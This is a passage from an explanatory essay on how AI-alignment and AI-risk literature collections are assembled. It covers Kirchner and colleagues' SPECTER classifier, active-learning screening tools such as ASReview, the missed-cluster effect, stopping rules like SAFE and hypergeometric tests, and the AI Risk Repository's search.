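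The task was deliberately hard because the classifier had to separate alignment papers from the papers they cite, and SPECTER is trained to give a paper an embedding similar to those of its citations.

Kirchner and colleagues then scored every paper in cs.AI, arXiv's artificial intelligence section. Most scored near 0% and some near 100%. The team chose a 75% threshold after looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and skimming papers, and added the 4,621 papers above it to the dataset.

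The classifier's scores depend on the share of positive papers in its training set, which was about 30%, so a score of 75% doesn't mean a 75% chance that a new paper is about alignment. If only 5% of cs.AI papers were about alignment and the rest resembled the negative examples, a paper scoring exactly 75% would have about a 27% chance of being relevant. Papers scoring well above the threshold would have a higher chance, and the irrelevant cs.AI papers were probably easier to reject than the negative examples, so the true precision could be much higher. The team reports no precision figure for the additions.

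### Neighbours as negative examples

Using cited papers as negatives makes sense because they help the classifier learn where the edge of the field is. With random papers instead, it could have reached a high AUC by learning to tell AI from biology, and would then have accepted much of cs.AI. Cohan and colleagues also found that hard negatives helped when training SPECTER itself, whose average score fell from 80.0 to 78.4 without them.

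But the cited papers also include work that alignment researchers were already drawing on, and new subfields may grow from such work. By labelling these papers irrelevant, the team trained the classifier to give low scores to others like them. They labelled a cited paper irrelevant because it was absent from a deliberately cautious list, so they probably mislabelled some relevant papers that the list had missed. They did not report that anyone had read the 1,679 papers to check. ETO's staff, by contrast, had read every article they marked irrelevant by hand.

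Researchers were already arguing over one group of neighbouring papers when Riedel and Deibel published their database. They included research "motivated by, and substantively informing" the safety of transformative AI, and aimed for near-complete coverage only for organisations with a safety focus. In the comments, a researcher who had co-written work on verification pointed out that the database covered DeepMind's robustness papers fairly thoroughly but left out closely related papers by other groups. Riedel added the papers the commenter named but expected a later review to drop them as too focused on near-term problems. He also said most of DeepMind's papers on the subject should go for the same reason, and that, as a layman, he could not judge which of the disputed papers were notable.

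Three years later, ETO counted robustness as a central part of AI safety. A robustness paper that an alignment paper cited but nobody had listed would have been a negative example for Kirchner and colleagues and could be a positive one for ETO. Non-experts also struggled to judge which papers belonged in the database. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) turned the database into a classification test with written instructions and 50 labelled examples. Crowdsourced workers reached an F1 score of 0.61, and GPT-3, then a leading language model, reached 0.66. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 0.34.

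Mislabelled negatives could also have lowered the measured AUC, though not by enough to explain most of the shortfall. If 20% of the negatives were really alignment papers and scored like the positives, an alignment paper would outscore a mislabelled one half the time. The AUC against the genuine negatives would then be (0.75 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8, or about 0.81.

Nobody has measured how many relevant papers the classifier missed because of this choice of negatives. To find out, someone would need to label a random sample of the 1,679 cited papers by hand, retrain the classifier without any that prove relevant or borderline, and compare the papers the two versions select from cs.AI. The bias towards safety organisations is less worrying than it looks, because SPECTER's input doesn't include author names or affiliations. The classifier could still select a robustness or value-learning paper by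 an unaffiliated student if its abstract resembled those on the list.

### Could the clusters have changed?

Before training the classifier, Kirchner and colleagues grouped the papers and posts into five clusters by running *k*-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, on the SPECTER embeddings. They labelled the clusters agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. After adding the 4,621 papers, they redrew their two-dimensional map of the field and found the five clusters still in distinct regions. They wrote that this stability made them "hopeful" that their description of the field would last, although they planned to monitor the field and publish updates.

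The check could not have shown much else, because SPECTER computes each embedding from a paper's own text, so adding papers cannot move the original ones relative to each other in the full space. Only the two-dimensional plot could change. UMAP, which makes the plot, positions each point based on its neighbours, so thousands of new points could have scrambled the picture, and it is mildly reassuring that they did not. But the team did not rerun the clustering. They coloured the original papers by their old clusters and the additions grey, so a sixth cluster made up of added papers would have appeared as a grey patch.

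The additions had also passed a classifier that used the same embeddings and was trained on papers from the same five clusters. Before the team drew the map, this classifier had excluded any subfield whose SPECTER embeddings fell on the wrong side of its boundary.

In principle, the classifier could have found a new group of papers far from any positive example, because a logistic regression on embeddings divides the space with a flat boundary and accepts everything on one side of it. The team reports instead that the additions seemed to fill gaps between alignment foundations and agent alignment. This may be a discovery about the field, but a classifier with a flat boundary would tend to fill the gaps between clusters whether or not the field was becoming more connected, because it accepts every point on the straight line between any two accepted papers.

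A better test would be to read a random sample of the cs.AI papers that the classifier rejected for scoring below 75% and see whether the relevant ones share a theme. Repeating the clustering with a different embedding would also help, because a second model would make different mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues cautioned that papers in the same cluster need not share a method or a research agenda, which fits what Yoo later measured. In the forum post, Kirchner's team suggested that differences between their map and other people's could help funders find neglected areas. A subfield that the classifier had filtered out would be missing from their map, and a funder could notice the gap only by checking another map.

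### What the classifier added

The additions were about six and a half times the 707 papers the team started with. Some of the 707 were probably also in cs.AI, so the combined total may be a little below 5,328. If at least a third of the additions were relevant, the classifier more than tripled the number of alignment papers in the collection. The people who kept the lists had been missing recent papers, and a classifier trained on those lists helped to fill the gap, so in this case the lists had frozen the collection more than the classifier did.

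Some evidence suggests that the classifier could recognise unfamiliar work. Although it was trained only on arXiv papers, it generally gave high scores to Alignment Forum posts, which are less formal and often have no abstract (the team used the opening paragraphs instead). But the forum was central to the community that had shaped the lists, so its posts were unfamiliar more in style than in subject. The classifier also rejected 1,000 quantum physics papers, though that was a much easier test.

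The team also noted that, with the additions included, the number of arXiv papers on alignment rose as quickly as the number of forum posts, as they had expected. This is weaker support than it seems, because a classifier that wrongly accepted a fixed percentage of cs.AI papers would also produce a rising curve if cs.AI was growing quickly.

The team also limited its search to cs.AI because most alignment papers on arXiv appear there. As a result, the classifier never scored papers filed only under machine learning or computational linguistics. Adding those sections would have been an easy way to look for work outside the field's familiar boundary.

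### What became of the dataset and the classifier

The dataset is still in use, but there is no sign that anyone still runs the classifier. The 2022 code repository, *alignment research dataset*, contains scripts for collecting documents and a list of papers, but no classifier. Kirchner and colleagues offered their analysis code on request.

Volunteers now maintain the collection as StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists 14,271 documents and warns that the posts from LessWrong, a related forum, overweight doom and existential risk. In 2026, someone working on the code described the Hugging Face copy as out of date. The volunteers gather documents using programs that copy particular websites, spreadsheets that people fill in, and rules about which tags a forum post must have. Their instructions do not mention the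 2022 classifier or state whether the 4,621 papers are still included. The classifier therefore seems to have been a one-off filter. Its mistakes could persist in any copy that still contains its selections, but there is no record of anyone using those selections to train a successor.

Others have since built similar systems. ai-safety-graph's *AI Safety Pipeline & Visualisation*, a public code project, filters arXiv papers by keyword, computes SPECTER2 embeddings and keeps the papers closest to the average of chosen "seed" papers. It also offers logistic regression, which draws a flat boundary instead. Closeness to an average is a stricter test for unfamiliar papers, because a paper can fail by being far from the average in any direction. The project's seeds date from August 2024 to August 2025, so at least its examples are recent.

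*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) used citations in the opposite way from Kirchner's team, counting a link to the existing field in a paper's favour without treating the field's neighbours as negative examples. It started from about 350 papers, gathered roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, pick out about 3,000 as AI safety research. Its compiler acknowledges that the result leans towards the starting papers. A relevant paper that cites only one or two of them never reaches Claude.

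## How active learning decides which papers a reviewer sees

ETO and Kirchner's team each trained a classifier on a finished set of labels and scored the literature with it. In active learning, labelling and scoring alternate. The first few labels determine which papers the reviewer reads next, and the reviewer's decisions on those papers become labels for the next round. A gap in the early labels can therefore last through a whole review, although a single "relevant" decision on an unexpected paper can close it.

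### The procedure

Most of the simulation studies below used ASReview, an open-source screening program from Utrecht University. It works as follows:

1. The reviewer supplies seed labels, with at least one relevant and one irrelevant paper.
2. The program turns every title and abstract into numbers. These can be word counts that give more weight to rare words (a scheme called TF-IDF) or an embedding.
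3. The program trains a classifier on all the labels so far.
4. The classifier scores every unlabelled paper, and the program ranks them.
5. The program shows the reviewer the top-ranked paper.
6. The reviewer marks it relevant or irrelevant, and the program adds this decision to the labels.
7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the reviewer stops and leaves the rest unread.

In step 5, the program could instead use uncertainty sampling, which picks the paper whose score is closest to the line between relevant and irrelevant, because a decision on that paper should improve the classifier most. In *Reducing systematic review workload through certainty-based screening*, Miwa, Thomas and colleagues (2014) found that showing the papers most likely to be relevant produced classifiers that were just as good, and was promising for speeding up screening whatever the topic. Reviewers mainly want to find the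 relevant papers, so ASReview normally shows the top-ranked one.

Step 3 has to be quick, because the new ranking should be ready before the reviewer finishes the current abstract. For years, ASReview's default was TF-IDF with naive Bayes, a simple method that compares how often each word occurs in relevant and irrelevant papers. Teijema, Hofstee and colleagues (2023), in *Active learning-based systematic reviewing using switching classification models*, found that it typically retrained in 0.03 seconds, compared with 59 seconds for a 17-layer neural network.

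Ranking records by predicted relevance finds many of the relevant papers early because they usually address one question in similar words. Each one the reviewer finds helps the classifier estimate which words predict relevance. Teijema and colleagues replayed the screening of 46,376 records, 63 of them relevant, for a review of relapse in depression. In the replay, the first 5% of records shown included 95% of the relevant papers.

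### When relevant papers form separate clusters

The ranking works less well if the relevant papers form clusters that share little vocabulary. Teijema and colleagues explain that a classifier can fit one cluster so closely that it has trouble finding papers from another, and that it can start identifying more papers in a cluster only once the reviewer has found one.

If the training papers do not represent the full range of relevant ones, the classifier rejects papers that use other terms. O'Mara-Eves, Thomas and colleagues (2015) call this hasty generalisation in *Using text mining for study identification in systematic reviews*. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007), in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, warned of a similar problem that machine-learning researchers call the missed cluster effect, in which active learning can miss entire clusters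 of relevant documents while it refines the boundary around those it has found. Singh, Thomas and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Improving Active Learning in Systematic Reviews*, found the same bias towards similar documents when they tested a simple form of active learning on review data.

Suppose a search for research on global catastrophes returns 1,000 records, of which 50 are relevant. Forty of these are about engineered pandemics, and ten are about food production after a nuclear war. To keep the arithmetic simple, the classifier uses only two words.

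| Records containing | Total | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| "pathogen" | 60 | 40 |
| "crop" | 30 | 10 |
| neither word | 910 | 0 |

The reviewer starts with one relevant paper that contains "pathogen" and one irrelevant paper that contains neither "pathogen" nor "crop". Training gives "pathogen" a positive weight but leaves "crop" at 0 because no labelled paper contains it. The program therefore shows all the pathogen papers first. After 61 decisions, the reviewer has found 40 of the 50 relevant papers.

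The other 939 records now have equal scores, so the program shows them in an arbitrary order. The first crop paper appears about 30 records later. If it is relevant, which has a one in three chance, "crop" gets a positive weight, the other 29 crop papers move to the top, and the reviewer finishes after about 120 decisions. If it is an ordinary farming paper, which has a two in three chance, "crop" gets a small negative weight, and the remaining 29 crop papers, including all ten relevant ones, drop to the bottom of the list. The reviewer would then reach the next crop paper only after about 970 decisions, and few reviewers would read that far.

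If the reviewer had started with one relevant paper from each cluster, all 50 would have appeared within 91 decisions.

Real abstracts have many more words, some of which would connect the two clusters. If most of the relevant papers and few irrelevant ones mentioned "catastrophe", the crop papers would appear soon after the pathogen ones. An abstract about pathogens that attack crops could also connect the clusters. Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, find that similarity between groups weakens the effect and rarity strengthens it.

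Tomanek and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose in a different task, finding names in text. They mixed newspaper sentences with biomedical ones so that no sentence contained both people's names and names of cancers, and made the people's names much rarer. When the 20 seed sentences contained no names at all, the program concentrated on the cancers and ignored the people. In one run that selected whole sentences, this lasted for almost 30,000 words. Anyone who had stopped before then would have had a reasonably good classifier for names of cancers and a useless one for people's names. The effect can be severe, but they had built the data to make it likely.

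### Work saved over sampling

Most simulation studies report work saved over sampling at 95% recall, or WSS@95:

WSS@95 = (share of records still unread when the reviewer has found 95% of the relevant papers) − 5%

The 5% is what a reviewer could save without a classifier. Someone who reads the papers in random order and stops after 95% of them will find, on average, 95% of the relevant ones. A WSS@95 of 0 therefore means the ranking was no better than random order.

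In the example, 95% recall means finding 48 of the 50 relevant papers.

| Seeds and first crop paper | Decisions needed to find 48 | WSS@95 |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant paper from each cluster | about 83 | 87% |
| Pathogen seed, first crop paper relevant | about 112 | 84% |
| Pathogen seed, first crop paper irrelevant | about 993 | −4% |

The measure reveals the missed cluster here because crop papers make up a fifth of the relevant papers. Like overall recall, it can't reveal a missed cluster that makes up less than 5% of the relevant papers.

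### What the simulations found

Researchers can simulate active learning by using the recorded decisions from a finished review in place of a reviewer. The program selects a paper, looks up the decision, retrains and repeats, which lets them rerun the same review thousands of times with different seeds and models. The simulation counts only papers that the original team accepted, so it tests whether active learning reproduces that team's boundary, including its outlying papers, but doesn't test anything about papers just beyond it.

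Van de Schoot, de Bruin and colleagues (2020), in *Open Source Software for Efficient and Transparent Reviews*, tested ASReview this way when they introduced it. They used four reviews and ran each 15 times, starting from one random relevant paper and one random irrelevant one. Ferdinands, Schram and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of active learning models for screening prioritization in systematic reviews*, extended the test to six reviews and seven models, again with 15 random pairs of seeds. The combination of TF-IDF and naive Bayes did best overall:

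| Review topic | Records | Relevant | WSS@95 | Recall after reading 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging health professionals | 1,847 | 100 | 71.7% | 65.3% |
| Post-traumatic stress over time | 5,031 | 38 | 91.7% | 99.6% |
| Fault prediction in software | 8,896 | 104 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| ACE inhibitors for heart disease | 2,235 | 41 | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| Viruses in farm animals | 2,304 | 114 | 71.2% | 73.9% |
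| Wilson disease | 2,333 | 23 | 83.4% | 87.3% |

These are best-case figures, because Ferdinands and colleagues tuned each model's settings separately for each review. The two weakest results came from the reviews with the highest share of relevant papers, about 5%. Part of the reason is that 10% of the records in the nudging review is only 185, which leaves little room for 100 relevant papers. Low recall after screening 10% of the records therefore does not necessarily mean that a cluster was hidden.

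Changing the seeds made little difference to the best model, whose WSS@95 had a standard deviation of at most 1.4 percentage points across the 15 starts. A different model was much less stable on the Wilson disease review, which had only 23 relevant papers. After 10% of the records were screened, the model's recall averaged 75.5%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

Larger studies have since used SYNERGY, an open collection of screening decisions from 26 finished reviews. In *Large-scale simulation study of active learning models for systematic reviews*, Teijema, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) ran more than 29,000 simulations, first with 13 combinations of text representation and classifier and then with 92. Active learning beat random order in every scenario, with results ranging from considerably better to near-flawless. This settles whether ranking saves work on average,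 but finding out which papers come last needs a separate, paper-by-paper analysis.

Reviews in a young field often start from a broad search that returns a mixture of subjects. *To include or not to include* (2026) describes the evidence on large, mixed datasets as limited, at least for one widely used screening procedure. But the variety may not be a serious problem. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods* (2025) compared screening tools on medical reviews of prognosis, whose abstracts vary more than those in other reviews, and concluded that this variation did not substantially reduce the tools' effectiveness.

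### Which papers come last

Ferdinands and colleagues also introduced a measure for individual papers called time to discovery, the number of records that the reviewer has to screen before a paper appears. Byrne, Hofstee and colleagues (2024) used it in *Impact of Active learning model and prior knowledge on discovery time* to study the papers that appear late in the screening of one SYNERGY dataset, a review of software fault prediction with 5,920 records and 48 relevant papers.

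They first ran ten models from the same seeds and picked out the five papers that took longest to appear on average. Four were only moderately late, appearing after an average of 372 to 467 records, or 6% to 8% of the pile. The fifth appeared after 1,682 records, or 28%. That is still earlier than in a random order, where a paper would appear after about half the pile on average, but a reviewer who trusted the ranking could easily have stopped before reaching it.

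The choice of model changed the order of the late papers considerably, and the text representation mattered more than the classifier. The hardest paper was last under nine of the ten models, but its position varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,076 records. It came especially late with doc2vec, an older kind of embedding. The order of the other four late papers varied more between models.

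Byrne and colleagues then kept the default model and used each of the 48 relevant papers in turn as the only relevant seed. The choice of seed made no significant difference to the order. The same three papers came last as in the first test, and the hardest one appeared after 1,318 records on average, with a standard deviation of only 20. Over 47 runs, a standard deviation that small means no single seed could have moved the paper more than about 140 places from that average.

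This is evidence against a missed cluster in that review. If the hardest paper to find had belonged to one, starting from another paper in the cluster should have brought it close to the top, as in the crop example. Starting from any of the other relevant papers did not, so it seems to have been isolated, at least in its vocabulary. Some of the hard-to-find papers did appear much earlier than usual in a few runs, but the same arithmetic limits these jumps to about 230 places. This is only one dataset, from a review that asked a narrow question, and a field that covers pandemics, AI and nuclear war could more easily contain separate clusters.

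The choice of seed paper also made little difference in the simulation of the depression review. Teijema and colleagues used each of the 63 relevant papers as a seed in turn, and WSS@95 stayed between 91.7% and 92.3%. Even the last relevant papers to be found appeared within the first 10% of records. To test whether these late papers mattered, they repeated the original meta-analysis without the last 5% and then the last 10% of papers found, roughly three and six papers. The main results hardly changed. One subgroup result went from just significant to just not significant because a single study was missing. The original reviewers said that neither their conclusions nor their clinical advice would have changed.

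The result is less reassuring for a living bibliography, where a missing paper may be the only one on its subject.

### Oddities or new ideas?

Missing abstracts don't fully explain the late papers in these simulations. Byrne and colleagues deleted the one record without an abstract and still had all 48 relevant papers. Ferdinands and colleagues also removed records without abstracts, and at least three of their reviews kept as many relevant papers as in the earlier ASReview study. Teijema and colleagues filled in the missing abstracts instead. These steps make the simulations tidier than real screening, where the classifier has very little to work with when a paper has only a title. The problem could be worse in AI safety, where many forum posts have no abstract.

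There is no evidence that the late papers contained new ideas either. Byrne and colleagues did not investigate why their five late papers were hard to find, but they suggest that the original team may have labelled them wrongly or that the papers' abstracts may differ from most of the others. Teijema and colleagues also leave this question open.

The most direct evidence comes from a study of Dutch medical guidelines by Harmsen and colleagues, which Byrne and colleagues describe. The program was very late to find some papers that clinicians had marked relevant but research methodologists had not included. When the researchers brought people together to discuss these papers, they found that the two groups had read the inclusion criteria slightly differently. The quality and coherence of an abstract also affected how soon the program found the paper.

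Some papers that appear late in the ranking were mislabelled or have badly written abstracts, and delaying these does little to freeze a field's boundaries. Delay matters more when clinicians and methodologists disagree about whether a paper is relevant, because in a young field these disputed papers are the ones that could move the boundary. If a ranking pushes them to the end, the team may never have the argument that Harmsen's participants had. Ferdinands and colleagues suggest that experts recheck the labels of the hardest papers, but this works only if someone has screened far enough to find them.

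Wrong labels are common enough that researchers have developed procedures to remove them, including one in *Addressing the challenges of reconstructing systematic reviews datasets*. In a young field, someone should read the disputed papers before any filter removes or relabels them.

### Varied seeds

Varying the seeds is the easiest remedy. It takes a few minutes and completely solves the problem in the two-cluster example, but it had almost no effect in the depression and software reviews, probably because neither contained a large hidden cluster. The evidence that seeds matter is better for more divided data. Vares (2025), in *AutoDiscover*, found that a neural network that always showed the most promising paper got stuck when it started from a single seed. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) cites earlier simulations in which a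 program sorted the papers into clusters and used these to choose the starting set. Combined with uncertainty sampling, this gave the best classification results of the strategies compared.

Reviewers can also find seeds by searching for particular terms. Levonian and Lee simulated this in *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification*. They found that early text searches can supply a classifier with relevant examples without making it worse on new documents, especially when relevant documents are rare. In an existential-risk review, the team would search separately for each threat and each school of thought it can name, but these searches do not help with a cluster that nobody on the team has heard of.

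Random starting papers can reach such a cluster, but finding a small cluster takes a large sample. For an even chance of finding at least one of the ten crop papers, a reviewer would have to read about 67 of the 1,000 records at random. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 260, more than twice as many as the whole review takes when the ranking works well. *The AI risk repository* used random starting papers and later switched models, so both remedies have already been used in research on AI risk.

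### A second model

The best direct evidence is for switching to a different model partway through a review. Teijema and colleagues replayed the depression review with ten relevant and ten irrelevant seed papers, which left 53 relevant papers to find, and switched models after 50 irrelevant papers in a row. The default model reached that point after 326 records, having found 40 of the 53. Switching was almost always better than keeping the default, especially when the new model used a different text representation. This fits what Byrne and colleagues found about the order of late papers.

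The gain from switching models depended on the starting model. Logistic regression with a modern sentence embedding had found 45 of the 53 relevant papers after 367 records, when it reached its 50th irrelevant paper in a row, and switching from it brought no improvement on average. The 17-layer network started slowly but was the only model to find all 53 before the test ended at 4,000 records. Its builders recommend starting with a light model and switching to a heavier one later.

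Switching models helps when one model places a relevant paper far from the other relevant papers and another places it closer, but not when the paper is wrongly labelled. A poorly chosen second model can also make things worse, as when doc2vec ranked the hardest-to-find software paper even lower.

Utrecht University has since changed ASReview's default model in version 2, which the university's *ASReview LAB* dates to May 2025. The new model reduces the workload by 26.1%, according to the university's *Launch ASReviewLAB v2*. The program is now at version 3. The studies of hard-to-find papers all used version 1 or earlier, so the papers they identified might appear sooner today, or different ones might come last. The older model is still used elsewhere. Kataoka and colleagues rebuilt it for their browser plugin and checked on six datasets that the rebuilt version's top 100 papers were identical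 to the original's.

### Random papers and other ways to widen the search

A program can also mix random papers into the ranking throughout the review. If every tenth paper were random in the unlucky version of the example, where the crop papers start at the bottom, the reviewer would read about 450 more records, on average, before a random pick turned up a relevant crop paper and moved the others up the ranking. That is about half as many as without random picks, but still far more than most reviewers would read. Random picks help less when the missing cluster is small, and small clusters are the most likely to be missed.

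Vares built a system that chooses among nine ways of selecting the next paper, including random selection and a method that favours papers unlike those already labelled. The system gives more weight to whichever method has worked recently. On the 26 SYNERGY reviews, it found relevant papers faster on average than random order or any of the fixed methods tested. But this result is the whole system's average speed, so it does not show how much the random picks contributed or whether they found isolated papers that the other methods would have missed.

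Another approach, "patient" active learning, randomly switches between classifiers trained on different parts of the record, such as the title, the abstract or the subject headings. *Using text mining for study identification in systematic reviews* reports that this approach did better than the three alternatives in its first test, but better than some strategies and worse than others in a later replication on some of the same data. The review also describes a method in which reviewers list words that suggest a paper is relevant or irrelevant, and the program ranks the unread papers by their ratio of relevant to irrelevant words. This ranking does not depend on which papers the reviewers have already accepted, so a team can add a new term before finding any paper that uses it.

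## When screening stops, and the papers left unread

A ranking saves work only if the reviewer stops before the end of it. In a simulation, researchers know how many relevant papers there are and can see when 95% of them have appeared. In a real review, nobody knows the total without reading everything, so reviewers adopt a stopping rule, a condition for leaving the remaining papers unread. A low-ranked paper is read later than others, but if the reviewer stops before reaching it, the review misses it unless someone finds it another way.

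### A run of irrelevant papers

The simplest rule is to stop after a set number of irrelevant papers in a row, often 50. The reasoning is that if relevant papers were still common, one would have appeared by then.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tested this rule and several others by replaying 21 finished reviews from medicine and computer science 100 times each. Stopping after 50 irrelevant papers in a row saved 41% of the reading on average, but in 39% of the replays it ended screening before 95% of the relevant papers had been found.

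The rule fails because a small share of a large pile can still be many papers. If 2% of 9,000 unread papers are relevant, that is 180 papers, yet someone reading the pile in random order would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finding none of them in the next 50. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen add that the same 2% means more missed papers when the classifier has worked well, because a good ranking brings the run of irrelevant papers sooner and leaves a larger pile unread.

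*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026), a review of methods for predicting faults in industrial equipment, used a version of this rule to screen 3,956 records. The team would read at least 8% and at most 33% of them, stopping between those limits after 50 irrelevant records in a row. Their first model reached that point after 613 records, 149 of them relevant. They then switched to a second model and found another 120 relevant records among the next 576. Stopping at the first run of 50 would have missed about 45% of the relevant records they eventually found. Some of the 120 may have been borderline, since the team later dropped many records for quality or scope.

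In a later batch of 1,026 records, Braun and colleagues reached their limit of reading 33% of the records before they found 50 irrelevant ones in a row. They had marked about a third of the records they read as relevant. They write that their rule implies about 5% of relevant studies may be missing, but that figure comes from simulations of other reviews, in which reading 8% to 33% of the records was typically enough for 95% recall. It does not measure how many studies they missed. Stopping after a run of irrelevant records does not guarantee any level of recall, with or without a cap on how many are read.

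### The SAFE procedure

Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, combine several simple checks, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. They discussed a draft with 26 information specialists, data scientists and reviewers before settling on four phases:

1. Label a random sample, for example 1% of the records. This gives the classifier its first labels and the team a rough estimate of how many relevant records there are.
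2. Use active learning until four conditions all hold. The reviewers have found every key paper on a list drawn up beforehand. They have read at least twice as many records as the estimated number of relevant ones. They have read at least 10% of all records. The last 50 or so records were all irrelevant.
3. Switch to a different model and continue until another 50 or so irrelevant records in a row.
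4. Rank the records that people marked irrelevant and reread the most promising ones, again until a run of about 50 produces nothing.

Boetje and van de Schoot suggest drawing the random sample from the oldest, intermediate and newest publications, because the meanings of scientific concepts change. This is a sensible precaution in a young field, though a 1% sample will contain few relevant papers from any one period.

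They also stress that the numbers are only examples, and they did not compare SAFE with other rules. SAFE promises no particular recall.

The list of key papers is the only condition that can reveal a specific paper that was ranked too low. But key papers are usually well known, and experts may name their colleagues' work, so Boetje and van de Schoot recommend keeping key papers out of the training labels and using them only as a check. A short list is also a weak check, because even if four key papers were typical of all relevant papers, a reviewer who had found only 80% of the relevant papers would still have found all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

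Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, followed all four phases in a review of software that detects lies in text. Their random sample of 158 of the 15,808 records contained eight relevant ones, which suggested about 800 in the whole collection. All four conditions held after they screened another 1,693 records, of which 381 were relevant. Switching to the second model led to only six more relevant records among the next 375. Rereading 220 records the screeners had rejected led to 20 more relevant ones, so in this review correcting people's mistakes added more than changing the model did.

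With the first eight, this makes 415 relevant records, about half the estimate. The other half could be among the roughly 13,600 records that nobody read, or the estimate could be wrong, since eight out of 158 is compatible with anything from about 350 to 1,500 relevant records. SAFE uses the estimate only to set a minimum amount of reading, here 1,600 records, so a team can meet every condition after finding half the relevant records it expected.

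The second model was also a weak test, because it used the same word counts as the first. Loconte and colleagues had planned to switch to sentence embeddings but found them too slow. In the depression review described earlier, changing the text representation had made the most difference. Reading 300 random unread records would probably have shown whether almost 400 relevant ones remained. If they did, the sample would contain eight or nine of them on average.

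### A test with a stated error rate

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed a stopping rule that does come with a statistical guarantee. After some active learning, the reviewer ignores the ranking and reads the remaining papers in random order, stopping once they can reject the hypothesis that recall is below a chosen target, such as 95%.

Let *a* be the number of relevant papers found before the random reading began, *r* the number found so far in total, and *τ* the target recall. Recall can only be below the target if the unread pile contained at least this many relevant papers when the random reading began:

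*K* = *r*/*τ* − *a* + 1, rounded down

The reviewer then uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite pile without putting anything back, to calculate how likely it would be to find so few relevant papers in the random sample if the pile had held *K* of them. If the pile had *N* papers and the reviewer has read *n* of them without finding a relevant one, the probability is close to (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*. When it falls below 5%, the reviewer can stop and report 95% recall with 95% confidence.

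Showing that screening can stop takes the most reading when relevant papers are few. In one of the computer science reviews, active learning had found 45 of 47 relevant papers with 5,029 still unread. The formula gives 45/0.95 − 45 + 1 = 3.4, so *K* is 3. Ruling out three relevant papers among the 5,029 would require reading about 3,200 at random and finding none relevant. In a medical review of radiation therapy, *K* was 13 with 3,369 papers unread, and reading about 690 would have been enough.

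The guarantee does not depend on the classifier. A poor ranking leaves more relevant papers in the pile, so the reviewer must read more, but the chance of stopping too early stays at about 5%. In a million simulated samples, the rate was within 0.2 percentage points of that. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not formally correct for repeating the test after each new paper, but the simulations suggest that this matters little. In their replays, the rule missed the 95% target 3.3% of the time, but it saved only 15% of the reading, compared with 41% for the run of 50.

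They also tried a version that skips the random reading and treats the latest papers in the ranking as if they were a random sample. It did better on both counts, saving 17% of the reading and missing the target in under 1% of replays. It relies on the assumption that papers near the top of the ranking are at least as likely to be relevant as papers chosen at random.

That assumption can fail for a hidden cluster of unfamiliar papers. In the unlucky version of the pandemic and crop example, once the reviewer has found the 40 pathogen papers, the ten relevant crop papers are at the bottom of the remaining 939, so the next 590 or so papers in the ranking are all irrelevant. The test that uses ranked papers would then give 95% confidence in 95% recall, when the true recall is 80%. Reading those 939 papers in random order would turn up a relevant crop paper after about 85 papers on average. Kataoka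 and colleagues' browser plugin now offers both a run-of-irrelevant rule and a hypergeometric test. A team worried about unfamiliar papers should check that the papers it uses in the test are a random sample.

### How the AI Risk Repository's team searched

Existential-risk and AI safety researchers have described few of their literature searches in enough detail for others to examine. The best documented is the one behind *The AI risk repository*, whose final version appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2026. Its team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and taxonomies.

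On 4 April 2024, the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for records in English. Each record's title, abstract or keywords had to include a term for artificial intelligence; "framework", "review" or a form of "taxonomy"; and "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

The team reports 17,288 records, of which people screened 7,945 and left 9,343 unread. Database searches supplied 13,171 records, and following citations and asking experts supplied 4,192. One person screened everything in the second group, so the unread records must all have come from the databases. The reviewers therefore read only about 3,800 of the 13,171 database records, or 29%, before they stopped. Their opening random sample supports this interpretation, since two people each labelled 1%, for a total of 264 records, which is 2% of 13,171.

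They followed SAFE, and after the first round of active learning they had met three of its four stopping conditions, including the run of 50 irrelevant records. They had not met the fourth because one of their four key papers was still several thousand places further down the model's ranking. When they switched from word counts to a neural network with sentence embeddings, both screeners found the paper within the first two records. The team attributes the low rank to a bug, but a word-counting model could also have ranked the paper that low if it used unusual words, and the jump after the switch fits that explanation too. Either way, a team using only the run of 50 would have stopped without finding a paper it already knew to be relevant.

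The team read 91 documents in full and included 43. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from citation chasing and nine from experts. By December 2025, further recommendations had added 31 documents.

### Were the other documents in the unread pile?

Just over half of the first 43 documents came from outside the ranked search. The methods and the supplement do not report whether any of these were among the 9,343 left unread. If they all were, the classifier led the team to miss half of the relevant literature in that search. But the search terms may have missed them, the databases may not have held them, or a screener may have rejected them.

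The records from databases and the records from citations and experts add up to 75 more than the total of unique records, presumably because 75 records turned up by both routes. If so, any document that the classifier buried and the other route recovered would be among those 75, and anyone with the team's files could look them up in an hour.

The supplement also numbers the 74 documents. The first 21 are in alphabetical order by author, and then the order breaks. This suggests that the first 21 came from the database search and numbers 22 to 43 came from citations and experts. The supplement's list of the most cited documents includes the titles of ten of those 22. Nine of these titles lack a word from at least one of the three groups of search terms. Some refer to "large language models" without mentioning AI, and others use "overview" or "survey", which were not search terms. The search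 could still have found these documents through their abstracts or keywords, but the titles show how easily it could miss a relevant one.

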